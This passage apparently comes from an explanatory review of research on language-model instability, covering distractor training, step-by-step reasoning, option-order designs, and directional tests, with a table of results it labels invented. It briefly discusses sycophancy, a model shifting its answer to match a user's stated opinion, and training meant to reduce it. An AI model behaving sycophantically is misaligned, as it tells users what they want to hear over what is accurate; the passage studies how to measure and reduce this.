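RARE added about 2 points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to the model forgetting earlier skills.

The paper's most striking result for RARE is an average score of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, compared with 38.1 for the outcome reward alone. But the mean of the 11 individual scores is 44.7, not 55.5, so the gain was about 6.5 points rather than 17.4.

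During training, the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell as the rewards for correct answers rose. This supports the explanation that models fail because they treat distractors as relevant. But Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to generate the hard distractors for training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that style of distractor. They also report better results on clean prompts, which suggests that some of the gain came from general improvement.

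### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces some kinds of instability but not others. Reasoning narrowed the differences between option letters for most of the models that Li and colleagues tested, and it made Qwen-3 models more consistent across paraphrases in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

Step-by-step reasoning helped much less with damaged text. In *Brittlebench*, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's average loss over three word-level edits only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. It improved accuracy, correcting about 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But the edits made the written reasoning worse, according to a judge model, and worse reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Reasoning at length won't help much if the model misreads the question at the start.

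With distractors, longer reasoning can even accompany lower accuracy. Reasoning is therefore a useful way to raise accuracy but an unreliable fix for instability.

### Ignoring differences that matter

A model can become more stable by using less of the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested a design that encodes every option without access to the question, which makes the answer independent of option order. This design would get a perfect stability score on a test that only shuffled the options, but its accuracy on questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT", was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. The average loss in accuracy over all datasets was smaller, at 7.4 points.

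Consistency training carries a similar risk when developers use it against sycophancy, as Google DeepMind did in 2025. It aims to make the model answer a question the same way whether or not the user adds an opinion. That is right if the opinion carries no information. But a user who writes "I think it's an infection, because the fever started after the operation" has also given a relevant fact, which a model that has learned to disregard such remarks may miss.

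To detect this, a tester can add directional tests, in which the edit should change the answer. In the train question, "95 minutes" could become "59 minutes", or "leaves at 14:40" could become "arrives at 14:40". The tester also makes harmless edits of about the same size, then runs both sets before and after the fix. The table gives invented results for two fixes.

| | Answer changes after a harmless edit | Answer changes correctly after a meaningful edit |
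|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 15% | 85% |
| Fix X | 5% | 86% |
| Fix Y | 5% | 70% |

Both fixes look equally good in the first column, but Fix Y has made the model less attentive. The test should include kinds of edit that did not appear in the training, since a model can become consistent only on familiar prompts. For sycophancy, the tester would pair each message that gives only the user's opinion with one that gives a new, checkable fact. A good fix should reduce the influence of the opinion without reducing that of the fact.
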